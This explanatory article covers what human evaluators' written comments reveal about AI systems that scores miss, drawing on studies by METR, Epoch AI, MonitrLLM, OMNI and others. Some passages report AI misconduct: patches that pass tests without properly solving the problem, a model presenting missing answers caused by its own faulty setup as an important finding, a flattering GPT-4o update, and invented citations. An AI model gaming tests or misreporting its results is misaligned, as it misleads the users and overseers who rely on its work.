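# What human evaluators' written comments reveal about AI systems that scores do not

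## Scores, comments and the people who write them

Researchers and developers evaluate an AI system by giving it tasks and judging its outputs. They may want to know whether a new version beats the old one, which of two products to buy, or whether a system is fit for release. The result is usually a score, which is any number that sums up quality, such as a percentage of correct answers, an average rating, or a share of comparisons won. Evaluators, the people who judge the outputs, sometimes also write comments, which are lines or paragraphs of free text about what was good or bad in an output. Comments take more effort to write than ratings and can't be averaged, which probably partly explains why research papers contain far fewer comments than scores.

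### The main kinds of score

Automatic metrics score a system's output without a human reader, usually by comparing it with a text that a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, a metric from 2002 that translation researchers still use, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. Suppose the human translator wrote "the meeting is off" and the system wrote "they have cancelled the meeting". A reader would accept either, but the system gets a low score because the two sentences share only the words "the meeting". Later metrics such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of meaning instead of the words themselves. They handle paraphrase better, but Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* that metrics of this type can treat a sentence and its negation as similar.

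Benchmark accuracy is simpler. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often with known answers, and accuracy is the share that a system gets right. A model that answers 870 of 1,000 exam questions correctly has an accuracy of 87%. For programming tasks, automatic tests replace the answer key, and the score is a pass rate.

To give a rating, an evaluator reads one output and picks a point on a scale, such as 4 out of 5 for clarity. The meaning of "clarity" depends on who set up the scale. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 478 evaluations of text-writing systems and found 204 names for the quality being judged, which it reduced to 71 distinct qualities. In 279 of the 478, the researchers who ran the evaluation published no definition of the quality.

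Evaluators can also state a preference by choosing the better of two answers to the same request. A system's win rate is the share of these choices it wins. OpenAI used this method for GDPval, a test built from real work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, in 44 occupations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models compared, to be as good as a human professional's or better.

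An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or criticises outputs directly. A developer might give it a news article, a summary of the article and the instruction to rate the summary's accuracy from 1 to 5, and get back a 3 with a few sentences of explanation. That explanation can look just like a human comment, but the word "comment" is best kept for what people write. LLM judges vary in how well they substitute for people. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a model to pick winners in GDPval, and it agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Oliva and colleagues list known weaknesses of LLM judges, including a bias towards long and polished answers and a tendency to give a different score when someone rewords the instructions.

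### What a comment adds

On 10 April a tenant asks an AI assistant for a letter telling her landlord that she is moving out, and mentions that her lease requires two months' notice. The assistant writes a polite letter that gives 31 May as her move-out date. She rates it 4 out of 5 and adds: "Nice tone, and short, which I wanted. But 31 May is only seven weeks off. I told it two months."

She might have given the same 4 to a letter with the right date but stiff wording. A developer who reads her comment knows which sentence was wrong, which instruction it broke, and that the tone doesn't need changing. The developer can also check the complaint by reading the request and counting the weeks, which would be impossible with only the score.

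Comments can also raise qualities that the form's rating scales don't cover. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had people judge the same machine-written texts by several methods, with an optional text box on every page. Most comments relied on the criteria the researchers had supplied, but some evaluators introduced their own.

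Span annotation falls between a score and a free comment. Evaluators mark the faulty passage and choose a label for the fault from a fixed list. *Large Language Models as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a sentence from a generated weather report, "Skies will be mostly clear, but winds will remain strong." An ordinary evaluation would give the sentence one score for faithfulness to the forecast data, while a span annotator marks the words that contradict the data and separately marks any that can't be checked against it. The annotations show where a fault is and roughly what kind it is, but evaluators can't record a kind of fault missing from the list or explain why a fault matters.

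Comments also leave things out. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people gave open remarks on writing by AI. Of these remarks, 32 were positive about its logic, 15 were negative and 81 did not mention it. The people who wrote those 81 may have found the logic sound, or may not have thought about it. Likewise, the tenant wrote nothing about whether the letter had the landlord's address right, and a developer would be unwise to read her silence as approval.

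### Who writes the comments

Some evaluations, such as GDPval, hire professionals to judge work from their own occupation. GDPval's evaluators spent over an hour on the average comparison and wrote detailed justifications for their choices. They were not told which model had produced which work, but Patwardhan and colleagues concede that style may have given some models away, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts catch faults that a lay reader would miss, but they are expensive, which is the reason OpenAI gives for also offering an automatic grader.

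Paid raters without special training cost less. Researchers recruit them through online platforms and usually test them first. Kasner and colleagues gave 230 people from the platform Prolific a qualifying task and kept the best 50, who then marked faults in weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports. Such work requires patience more than professional expertise. A newer worry is that some raters cheat by having a language model do the task for them, as Reiter (2026) notes in *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test text-writing systems.

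Users who report on their own tasks know what they wanted, which experts and paid raters can only infer from the request. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a benchmark of remote work, tries to narrow that gap by telling evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and taking the majority view of three. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time on its main measure. This agreement is reassuring, but it does not establish that the actual client would have been satisfied.

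Real use also reveals faults that staged tests miss. Reiter describes a 2026 experiment by Andrew Bean and co-authors in which language models handled health queries well when they received a written scenario directly or when another model played the patient. Performance dropped sharply when real people asked the questions, often in a muddled way. Those people were still working from scenarios, and Reiter would rather see studies of patients asking about their own health. Users also miss some faults, since someone who asks about a drug dose is unlikely to notice that the answer is wrong.

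Users rarely serve as evaluators in published research. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 recent papers in which people judged long texts written by AI. Among the papers that gave any details about their evaluators, half used experts, 31% used students, and 13% used their own authors. The typical study had three evaluators.

### How the practice developed

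Long before chatbots, usability testers asked people to think aloud while using a product, and survey designers put a blank box for comments after the tick boxes. Popp and colleagues draw on this tradition. They interviewed 20 people, five for each scoring method, and justify the small sample by citing Jakob Nielsen and Thomas Landauer's 1993 model of how usability problems are found. Five people can reveal many problems but, as Popp and colleagues acknowledge, cannot settle which of two models is better.

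Natural language generation, the branch of computing that builds systems to write text, developed differently. According to Reiter, none of the 25 papers at its main conference in 1990 included a structured test with numbers; researchers defended their systems by argument. Ten years later they were trying many methods, from human ratings to automatic metrics. By 2010 BLEU and its counterpart for summaries, ROUGE, had become standard in the wider field of language processing, while specialists in text generation still preferred human judgement, mostly in the form of rating scales and rankings. Comments remained rare. Of the 478 evaluations published between 2000 and 2019 that Howcroft and colleagues catalogued, 207 scored outputs one at a time, 72 compared them, and only 20 gathered qualitative feedback.

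Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) set out to catalogue the errors that text-writing systems make, using past conference papers, but gave up because the papers described so few. For *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, they then counted error analyses, meaning studies that identify errors, sort them into kinds and report how often each kind occurs. Among papers that presented a working system, none of the 16 from the 2010 conference, one of the 20 from 2015 and four of the 35 from 2020 included an error analysis. Of those 71 papers, 42 mentioned no errors in the output.

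Van Miltenburg and colleagues argued against relying on ratings because a rating only estimates average performance on a few abstract qualities. It doesn't show how bad the worst output is or which errors lowered the score. They pointed to a contest in which systems with similar human ratings behaved very differently. An error analysis can start from a ready-made list of errors or from evaluators' comments, and they cited a 2015 project that grouped a system's errors by what evaluators had written about them. They also advised researchers to describe the fault in the text and to be cautious about naming its cause. A tenant can see that a date is wrong, for example, but not whether the assistant overlooked the notice period or miscounted the weeks.

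The same group later surveyed researchers about what kept them from doing error analysis. *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, by Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, reports 72 responses. The main obstacle was lack of time, and respondents also cited the lack of a standard method. Of the 23 respondents with experience of error analysis who answered the question, 22 would consider doing another. People who fill in a survey about error analysis probably like it more than most researchers do, so this figure may not represent the whole field.

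Since then the largest change has been the arrival of LLM judges. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. Automatic metrics appeared in about 95% of them throughout. LLM judges went from under 1% of papers before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Mei and colleagues also found a decline in the share of papers using human evaluators, although the number of such papers grew. At ACL, a leading conference on language and computing, people judged the outputs in 192 of 289 papers on long-form text in 2023, and in 351 of 806 in 2025. Yang and colleagues also found that papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely to include human evaluation than papers without one, so the falling share does not establish that machines are simply replacing people.

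Mei and colleagues list six forms that human judgements took in their 284 papers, and free text is not one of them. The most common were yes-or-no verdicts (26%), pairwise comparisons (22%) and agreement scales (22%). In May 2026, Reiter still called evaluation in the field "almost always quantitative", with some use of error analysis and participants' free-text comments. But he sees more studies asking knowledgeable people to mark specific problems, because current models write so fluently that a general rating no longer separates their texts well.

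The GDPval team grouped its experts' written justifications by the reason for each choice, and found that three of the four models it examined lost most often because they failed to follow instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) uses a language model both to describe the fault in each failed output and to group the faults into types, and checks the results against human notes.

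### From a comment to a change

The tenant's remark about the seven weeks goes into a file with several hundred others. An analyst reads them and gives each a code, a short label for the problem described; hers might be "date too early". This is called coding, or open coding when analysts make up the labels as they read. Some analysts now give part of the job to a language model, known as an LLM coder. The analyst then groups codes that describe the same kind of fault into a failure category, such as "breaks a condition the user stated". Van Miltenburg and colleagues did much the same with the open answers to their own survey, labelling them and then building themes from the labels. Next, the analyst counts the comments in each category and considers how much harm each kind of fault could do. If forty people report broken conditions and the developers can reproduce the fault, they might change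 the assistant's instructions or retrain the model, write a new test from requests that contain deadlines, and hold back the next version until it passes.

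## How a good score can conceal a failure

The tenant gave her letter 4 out of 5 even though it broke the one condition she had set. If the developers average a thousand such ratings, they will get a respectable number and still not know that the assistant gets notice periods wrong. An average can also hide a few terrible outputs among many good ones. Nobody may have measured the quality that failed, or an automatic test may check only part of the job. Sometimes the evaluator sees the fault and forgives it, or fixes it and moves on. Comments can help in all these cases, but a better score would have exposed some of the faults without them.

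### Averages

Suppose evaluators rate 100 answers from each of two systems. System A gets 80 ratings of 4 and 20 of 5, while System B gets 80 ratings of 5 and 20 of 1. Both average 4.2, but A is good every time and one in five of B's answers gets the lowest possible rating. A user who wants ideas for dinner might reasonably prefer B, because it is excellent more often and its bad answers do no harm, but B is the wrong choice for letters to landlords, where a bad answer can do harm.

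A bar chart of the ratings shows B's failures without any need for comments, and so does the share of answers rated 1. The median, another common summary, makes B look better than A, since it is 5 for B and 4 for A. Researchers could answer much of Van Miltenburg and colleagues' complaint that ratings hide the worst outputs by publishing the full distribution.

A developer can also split the ratings by type of request. If all 20 of B's failures came from requests that mention a deadline, B's average on those requests would be 1, which is hard to miss. But the developer would have to suspect deadlines already to make that split. A thousand requests can be divided in many ways, such as by length, language, topic or time of day, and most of them would scatter the 20 failures among the successes. One comment like the tenant's would show the developer which split to make.

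### Qualities that nobody measured

Suppose two systems, C and D, answer questions about medicines, and each gets 70 ratings of 5, 20 of 4 and 10 of 2. Their ratings are identical, so no average, median, bar chart, share of low ratings or other calculation on the ratings can distinguish the systems.

The comments beside the ten 2s are quite different. Evaluators write things like "Correct, but so curt that I had to read it twice" about C, and "This is the adult dose. I asked about a six-year-old" about D. C needs a friendlier manner, but D's answer could put a child in hospital. An evaluator who feels strongly about tone and one who spots a wrong dose may both take off three points, because the scale doesn't separately measure how much harm an answer could do.

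A new score could also separate C from D. The developers could check every dose in every answer against a reference book and publish the share that is right. Nobody would then need to read comments to compare the two systems on doses, but somebody must first think of measuring doses. Most developers would in this example, even without comments. Less obvious qualities are easier to overlook, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o without a specific test for flattery.

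### Tests that check only part of the job

Programming has unusually good automatic tests, and it also has experts who routinely judge what the tests leave out. In an open-source project, anyone may read the code and propose a patch, a set of changes that fixes a problem or adds a feature. The project's maintainers read the patch, comment on it, and either accept it or ask for changes. Benchmarks for AI programmers usually omit this review. They run the patched program on prepared examples and count the patch as correct if the program produces the expected results.

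METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared the two ways of judging. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji, which can consist of several characters. The developer who originally did this task had written 26 tests for it, which the model could not see. Such tests can check whether the function returns the right piece of text, but not whether another programmer will understand the function from its documentation.

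The model passed all the tests in about 38% of its attempts, with a wide margin of error. METR's researchers read 15 of its patches, each for a different task, and judged that none was fit to accept as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. One also didn't perform its main function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the average task.

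Missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting were about as common in patches that passed as in those that failed. If that pattern held more widely, a pass rate would be almost useless for detecting these faults. But four passing patches are far too few to show whether it does, and the judges were METR researchers who did not maintain either project. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software.

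In March 2026, METR ran a larger comparison using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. They accepted each patch or requested changes, picked the main reason for any rejection from a short list, and wrote feedback in their own words. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch.

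Maintainers are strict and don't always agree with one another, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted rate of 50%.

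Even after this adjustment, the models' pass rate on the tests was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate, compared with 34.9 points without it. The smaller figure is fairer because it accounts for maintainers' strictness towards human work too. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass. The tests rarely rejected good work. METR also showed the maintainers some patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a good patch.

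The acceptance rate is itself a score, so METR could have found the 24-point gap without asking maintainers for their reasons. The reasons become useful when scores barely change. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor Claude Opus 4, the share of tasks that satisfied both the tests and the maintainers barely rose. But many tasks had moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality, for faults such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. The share doesn't reflect this improvement, which matters because a maintainer can often fix those faults fairly quickly, while a patch that doesn't solve the problem may be worthless.

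Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher acceptance rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in their written reasons the maintainers also reported more cases in which its patches passed the tests without properly solving the problem.

Three of the newer models also scored almost the same on the tests. On the same 95 problems, Claude Opus 4 produced 60 passing patches for the maintainers to review, GPT-5 produced 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 63. Yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. A company choosing a model by its pass rate would have seen almost no difference, and its programmers would have discovered the gap in quality later, when they had to clean up the code.

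METR used a short list of reasons for rejection: the patch doesn't work, it breaks other code, or its quality is poor. Like the labels in span annotation, these categories leave out the details. "Code quality" could mean a badly named variable or 200 unnecessary lines, and one has to read the maintainers' written feedback to find out which. Some rejections ended up under "other" because nobody had documented the cause.

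The 24 points are probably not a fixed limit on what AI programmers can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after hearing from the maintainers. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the code-quality problems. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models are considerably stronger. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

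Evidence from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that stronger models have not closed the gap between benchmark scores and the quality of finished work in other occupations. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In autumn 2026, its staff also graded models by hand on tasks from their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each had about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

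The graders used a rubric made up of the standards Epoch applies to its own employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric's items on average. They explain that a manager would still have rejected or sent back every one of the tasks behind that figure.

Averaging is again part of the problem, this time within a single piece of work. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other language models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its conclusion would have been wrong even if it had met every rubric item on layout, clarity and working code. Claude Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, drew a chart too crowded to read easily.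 That fault is much less serious, but if the score is the percentage of items met, both faults could lower it by the same amount.

The 65% also leaves out some successes. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

In November, Epoch published results for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees. The October results had also differed from the index, but by less. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166, while the graders rated them equal.

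A better score can reveal a 17-point gap between two averages. Epoch's rubric did so because people wrote down what good work requires and then checked each item. The result comes from a small set of tasks from one organisation, so another employer might find a different gap or none. The averages also don't show why one model did worse.

Written reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra suggest one possible explanation. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and that feedback on it has been mostly negative. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged at the release that the company still had to make its models nicer to work with. Most benchmarks state their tasks precisely, so a model could do very well on them while often misjudging a vague request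 from a colleague. This is only one commentator's impression of the feedback, and nobody has shown that misread requests account for the 17 points. Even so, Epoch's graders could check for misread requests, a problem they could not have identified from the index.

### Evaluators who forgive or work around a fault

The evaluators discussed so far have been strict, but ordinary users are often lenient, even about faults they have noticed. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students at a university in the north-eastern United States to use ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks. MonitrLLM is a browser extension with a short form. After a conversation, students could use the form to describe what they had tried to do and how it went, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and attach a link to the conversation.

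The researchers ended up with 194 conversations they could read in full. Two of the researchers independently coded every conversation, reading the student's stated purpose and comment before the transcript. They then met to settle their disagreements.

The average satisfaction rating was 4.19, and about 80% of the conversations got a 4 or 5. Only 6.2% got a 1 or 2, yet the researchers counted 45 failures, or 23.1% of the conversations.

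Most of these failures would not have shown up in the full distribution of ratings, which was enough to expose system B. Only 12 conversations received a 1 or 2, so at least 33 of the 45 failures received a 3 or higher. About 27 conversations received a 3. Even if all of those and all 12 lower-rated conversations had failed, that would account for about 39 failures, so at least about six must have received a 4 or 5.

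One student sent 16 follow-up messages in a single conversation and rated it 4. In a comment, the student described the answers as "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time" and mentioned wrong facts and citations. Ojewale and colleagues found no sign of failure in the transcript, which looked like a long and productive exchange. Another student asked for 25 reputable, up-to-date sources, found four of them useful, and also gave a 4.

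Students might give a flawed answer a good score because the form asked how satisfied they were, and an answer can be flawed but still save an afternoon of work. Four good sources may be useful to a student who had none before. A third student noticed that ChatGPT had taken some section numbers from an old edition of a text, and remarked that this was "not too difficult to work around, but notably wrong". The mistake did that student little harm, but a student who didn't own the new edition could have copied it into an essay.

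Low expectations also raise ratings. One student called some brainstorming "really generic" but thought this was inevitable, and even preferable, since ChatGPT didn't know much about them. Another got frustrated and fell back on simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. Any ratings that student gave the simple tasks were probably good, partly because ChatGPT had failed at something harder.

Ojewale and colleagues sorted the 45 failures into six categories:

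| Failure category | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered a different question from the one intended | 15 | 2.80 |
| Dissatisfaction without a clear reason | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts that never reached a usable result | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual errors or invented details | 7 | 3.57 |
| Refusal or lack of an ability | 1 | 4.00 |
| Missing or inadequate sources | 1 | 4.00 |
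| No failure observed | 149 | 4.54 |

Students lowered their scores more for conversations that made no progress than for conversations that contained false statements. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that students whose conversations contained factual errors had probably noticed only some of them. Irritation may matter too, since an unproductive conversation is more annoying than a confident false statement. With only seven factual errors, the difference could also be chance. Still, it should worry a developer who plans to read the lowest-rated conversations first and stop when time runs out, because they would spend that time on misunderstandings and might never reach the invented references.

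Ranking types of task by their ratings could even put them in the wrong order. Requests for plans and advice had an average rating of 4.00, lower than the 4.16 for programming, but only 3 of the 26 planning conversations failed, compared with 8 of the 25 programming conversations. A developer who used only satisfaction ratings to decide what to improve first would have started with planning.

Conversation length can also mislead. A long conversation may consist of a user correcting bad answers, though a company might take it as a sign that people enjoy its product. In this study, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange. Some of that difference follows from the definitions, because one category of failure, repeated attempts, requires follow-up messages. Even with the ten conversations in that category excluded, about 24%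 of conversations with follow-ups failed, roughly double the rate for single exchanges.

Two weaknesses in the study limit what these figures can support. The first is that the students chose what to report. Ojewale and colleagues told them to submit conversations they considered worth reflecting on, good or bad, and encouraged at least one report a day. The 23.1% is therefore the failure rate among conversations that students found notable, not among all their conversations. People may remember a failure better than a routine success, which would raise the figure. Errors that students never noticed would lower it, because the researchers counted a failure only if the student had signalled one.

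That rule leads to the other weakness, because a student could signal a failure either in the comment or by giving a low rating. Counting low ratings as failures pulls down the average rating of failed conversations. Failed conversations averaged 3.02 and the rest 4.54, but that gap of 1.52 points is partly a product of the definition, so it does not by itself show that satisfaction tracks success.

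The finding that many failures had decent ratings holds despite this problem. Counting low-rated conversations as failures lowers the failed group's ratings, yet the researchers still found many failures rated 3 or 4. Whether all of them were failures is debatable. The student with the 16 follow-ups, for example, was content with answers that were right about nine times in ten, so one could call that conversation a flawed success. Either way, the developers would want to know about the false citations.

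Ojewale and colleagues propose automatically collecting a random sample of conversations, with users' permission, alongside the ones users pick. Comparing the two failure rates would show how much users' choice of conversations affects the results. They also suggest asking users for more detail when they report low satisfaction. This should leave less dissatisfaction unexplained, but the student who found four useful sources out of 25 would not have been asked, because they gave the conversation a 4.

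## Getting evaluators to write useful comments

Developers decide when to ask evaluators for details, whom to ask, how to word the question, how many comment boxes to put on the form and whether evaluators may leave them blank. All of these choices affect what evaluators write, sometimes a great deal. But researchers have seldom tested them one at a time, so the evidence is much weaker for some than for others.

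### Wording the question

Many forms end with an empty box and a label such as "Any comments?". Popp and colleagues used one, inviting their 20 evaluators to write about the design of the survey, how they made their decisions, or anything else. A companion paper by Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues, *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, reports that people filled in only 66 of these boxes, or 18.3%. Often they did so only after a researcher in the room reminded them that they could write down what they had just said aloud, so the open invitation alone wasn't enough to make them write down opinions they clearly had.

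The researchers then narrowed the request in the comment box, asking evaluators only to explain how they had reached their decisions. A questionnaire at the end covered the survey itself. Five new people judged the same texts. Their response rate was 130% higher than before, and they wrote an average of 177 words, up from 52. They also took 16 minutes longer on average, mostly because they were writing.

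The wording probably helped, but Mertsiotaki and colleagues redesigned the whole page at once. They added an introduction, made the definitions easier to find, and kept the text in view while people answered, which must make it easier to comment on a particular sentence. The new group also had only five people, so one keen writer could have raised the average considerably.

Suppose a company testing an assistant that summarises meetings asks its staff to "please share any feedback on the quality of this summary." A project manager might write, "Pretty good, a bit off in places." The developers can't do much with that because they don't know which places the manager means, or whether "off" means wrong, incomplete or badly phrased.

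A better prompt would be "What would you have to change before sending this summary to your team? Copy any words that are wrong and tell us what is right. List anything important that is missing. Tell us what you didn't check." The same manager might now write, "'Priya will send the budget on Friday' is wrong. Tom took that over because Priya is away. The summary doesn't mention the office move, which was half the meeting. I didn't check the sales figures."

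The new prompt replaces "quality", which every reader defines differently, with the practical question of whether the text could go to the team. The developers can use the copied words to find the faulty sentence, and they can check the correction against a recording of the meeting. Asking about omissions matters because people easily forget to mention what isn't on the page. The developers also learn from the manager's last remark that nobody has confirmed the sales figures, which they might otherwise have assumed were fine.

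Because this prompt asks only about problems, the developers may change something that people liked, unless they add a question about what should stay the same. The prompt will also bring in more complaints than the old one even if the summaries are no worse, so a team that rewrites its prompt halfway through a project can't compare the number of complaints before and after.

### A box for each criterion

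A form can have a separate comment box for each quality the researchers want to study, instead of one open question. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a large scale in health care. OMNI has ten criteria: accuracy, safety, recognising uncertainty, completeness, clear communication, empathy, awareness of context, referencing, following instructions, and avoiding coercion. For each one, a clinician chooses one of four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", or marks it as not applicable, and can explain the choice in a notes field.

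The first draft had six broader criteria and a sliding scale from −10 to +10. One criterion combined completeness with safety, so a low rating could mean a missing detail or a dangerous recommendation. Over three rounds of revision, a panel of 23 experts separated such pairs and removed the neutral answer, so evaluators had to lean one way or the other.

Fifteen clinicians then used the rubric to judge 250 outputs from four kinds of task. They gave 9,600 ratings and wrote 4,010 comments. That is about 42 comments for every 100 ratings, although the form asked evaluators to justify their ratings. The six most frequent themes for each task were as follows, with the number of times each one came up:

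| Task | Outputs | Leading complaints | Leading praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering health questions from Reddit | 100 by AI, 50 by people with a "Physician" tag | Factual errors (40), irrelevant or wordy text (35), no references (33), no clarifying questions (22), ignoring the user's feelings (19) | Sound content (19) |
| Making health images and videos | 40 by AI | No references (85), factual errors (58), not noticing missing context (54), poor handling of safety (46), inaccuracy through omission (45), confusing or harmful visual errors (43) | None in the top six |
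| Answering pharmacists' training questions | 40 by AI | Key parts missing (73), no references (44) | Clear communication (53), adequate safety (36), following the request (36), sound content (35) |
| Writing letters from cancer specialists to family doctors | 20 by AI | Insensitivity or no patient perspective (24), illogical structure (22) | Clear communication (29), sound content (24), respectful tone (24), acknowledging uncertainty (23) |

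These counts add up to 922, so the leading themes cover less than a quarter of the 4,010 comments, even if no comment was counted twice. A reader who saw only this table would miss the less common points in the rest.

The clinicians often chose different ratings for the same output. Two of them gave exactly the same answer 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the task. If "agree" and "strongly agree" count as one answer, and the two kinds of disagreement as another, the range rises to 59.3–79.6%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about degree. Cornelisse and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement and gives partial credit for near misses. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

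The counts in the first row of the table combine comments on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the human replies, so they can't be read as a list of what chatbots get wrong when they answer health questions. Both models received positive accuracy ratings more than 90% of the time, and the human replies did significantly worse. Many of the 40 comments about factual errors may therefore describe mistakes by people on Reddit. Many of the 19 complaints about ignored feelings may also be about the human replies, which had lower empathy ratings too. The people who wrote those replies don't represent physicians in general, because they were volunteers on a public forum and the researchers did not verify their credentials.

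AI produced all the outputs in the other three tasks, but the counts still combine different systems. A developer at OpenAI can't tell from these counts how many of the 73 complaints about missing parts concerned GPT-5. The ratings are a clue, because GPT-5 did significantly worse than Gemini on completeness in that task, but an actual count would require the themes for each model separately.

The boxes also influenced what the clinicians wrote about. Their most frequent complaint about images and videos was a lack of references. Few people would volunteer that about a picture, but the form had a box for references, and clinicians filled it in. The form may partly explain why a lack of references was among the leading themes in three of the four tasks. The complaint is reasonable, since a health video without sources is hard to check, but the number of comments is a poor guide to how much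 clinicians would have cared about references if nobody had asked.

Sometimes a fault fits in more than one box. In the image and video task, 45 comments described outputs as inaccurate because something was missing, which is also a matter of completeness. Popp and colleagues' evaluators similarly struggled to tell readability from fluency, and comprehensibility from understandability, even with definitions. People given several overlapping boxes may repeat themselves or leave some blank.

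On the other hand, a comment box for each criterion reduces the problem of silence. A clinician asked whether an answer admits uncertainty may notice false certainty they would otherwise have missed. A sensible compromise is to ask one open question first and show the specific boxes on the next page, so the criteria can't influence the first answer. Evaluators could also use the open question to raise faults that have no box. Twelve of the 15 clinicians thought some projects would benefit from extra criteria, such as resistance to invented facts.

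OMNI's figures come from a trial in which all 15 evaluators belonged to the research team and were not paid for the work. One of them helped develop the rubric, rated outputs with it and did the main coding of the comments. To guard against bias, a colleague who had done no rating reviewed the codes without knowing who had written each comment. The researchers did not record how long the forms took, so hospitals can't yet tell how much clinician time OMNI would need.

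### An overall verdict with a reason

The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, took the opposite approach. Its 240 projects include product designs, animations, building plans and video games, and freelancers had already done most of them for pay. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces its own version, which an evaluator compares with the freelancer's.

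In early trials, the researchers wrote a detailed rubric for each project. They dropped the rubrics because an agent could satisfy the items and still produce work below professional standards, especially in design. For example, a logo can have the right name, colours and dimensions but look amateurish. Epoch AI's graders had the same problem with their rubric.

The evaluators chose one of three verdicts and had to justify it in writing: a reasonable client would reject the AI's work, accept it, or find it better than the freelancer's. This was quicker than working through a long rubric because they could go straight to the worst problem. Evaluations took an average of 11.4 minutes, for projects that had taken people an average of 28.9 hours.

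The verdict is a score, and at the time it was almost useless to developers deciding what to fix in an agent, because even the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects. The justifications were much more informative. The researchers grouped those from about 400 evaluations and found four common kinds of failure, which could occur in the same deliverable: poor quality (45.6% of the AI's deliverables), missing or incomplete parts (35.7%), corrupted or unusable files (17.6%), and inconsistencies (14.8%).

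An agent that delivers an empty file needs a different fix from one that makes childlike drawings, though both get the lowest verdict. One agent made an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Some drew a house that looked different from one view to the next, or narrated in a robotic voice. The largest category, "poor quality", is as vague as METR's "code quality" and could refer to the drawings or the voices.

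The instructions probably affected these percentages. Evaluators were told to stop as soon as they found a flaw that made the work unusable. This saves time, but a justification may then describe only the first serious fault. If a file won't open, for example, nobody can comment on the design inside it. The training materials also described faults common in AI work, such as unreadable text in images and objects that look different in different files. Evaluators who have just watched a video about such faults are more likely to spot them, and may pay less attention to unfamiliar ones.

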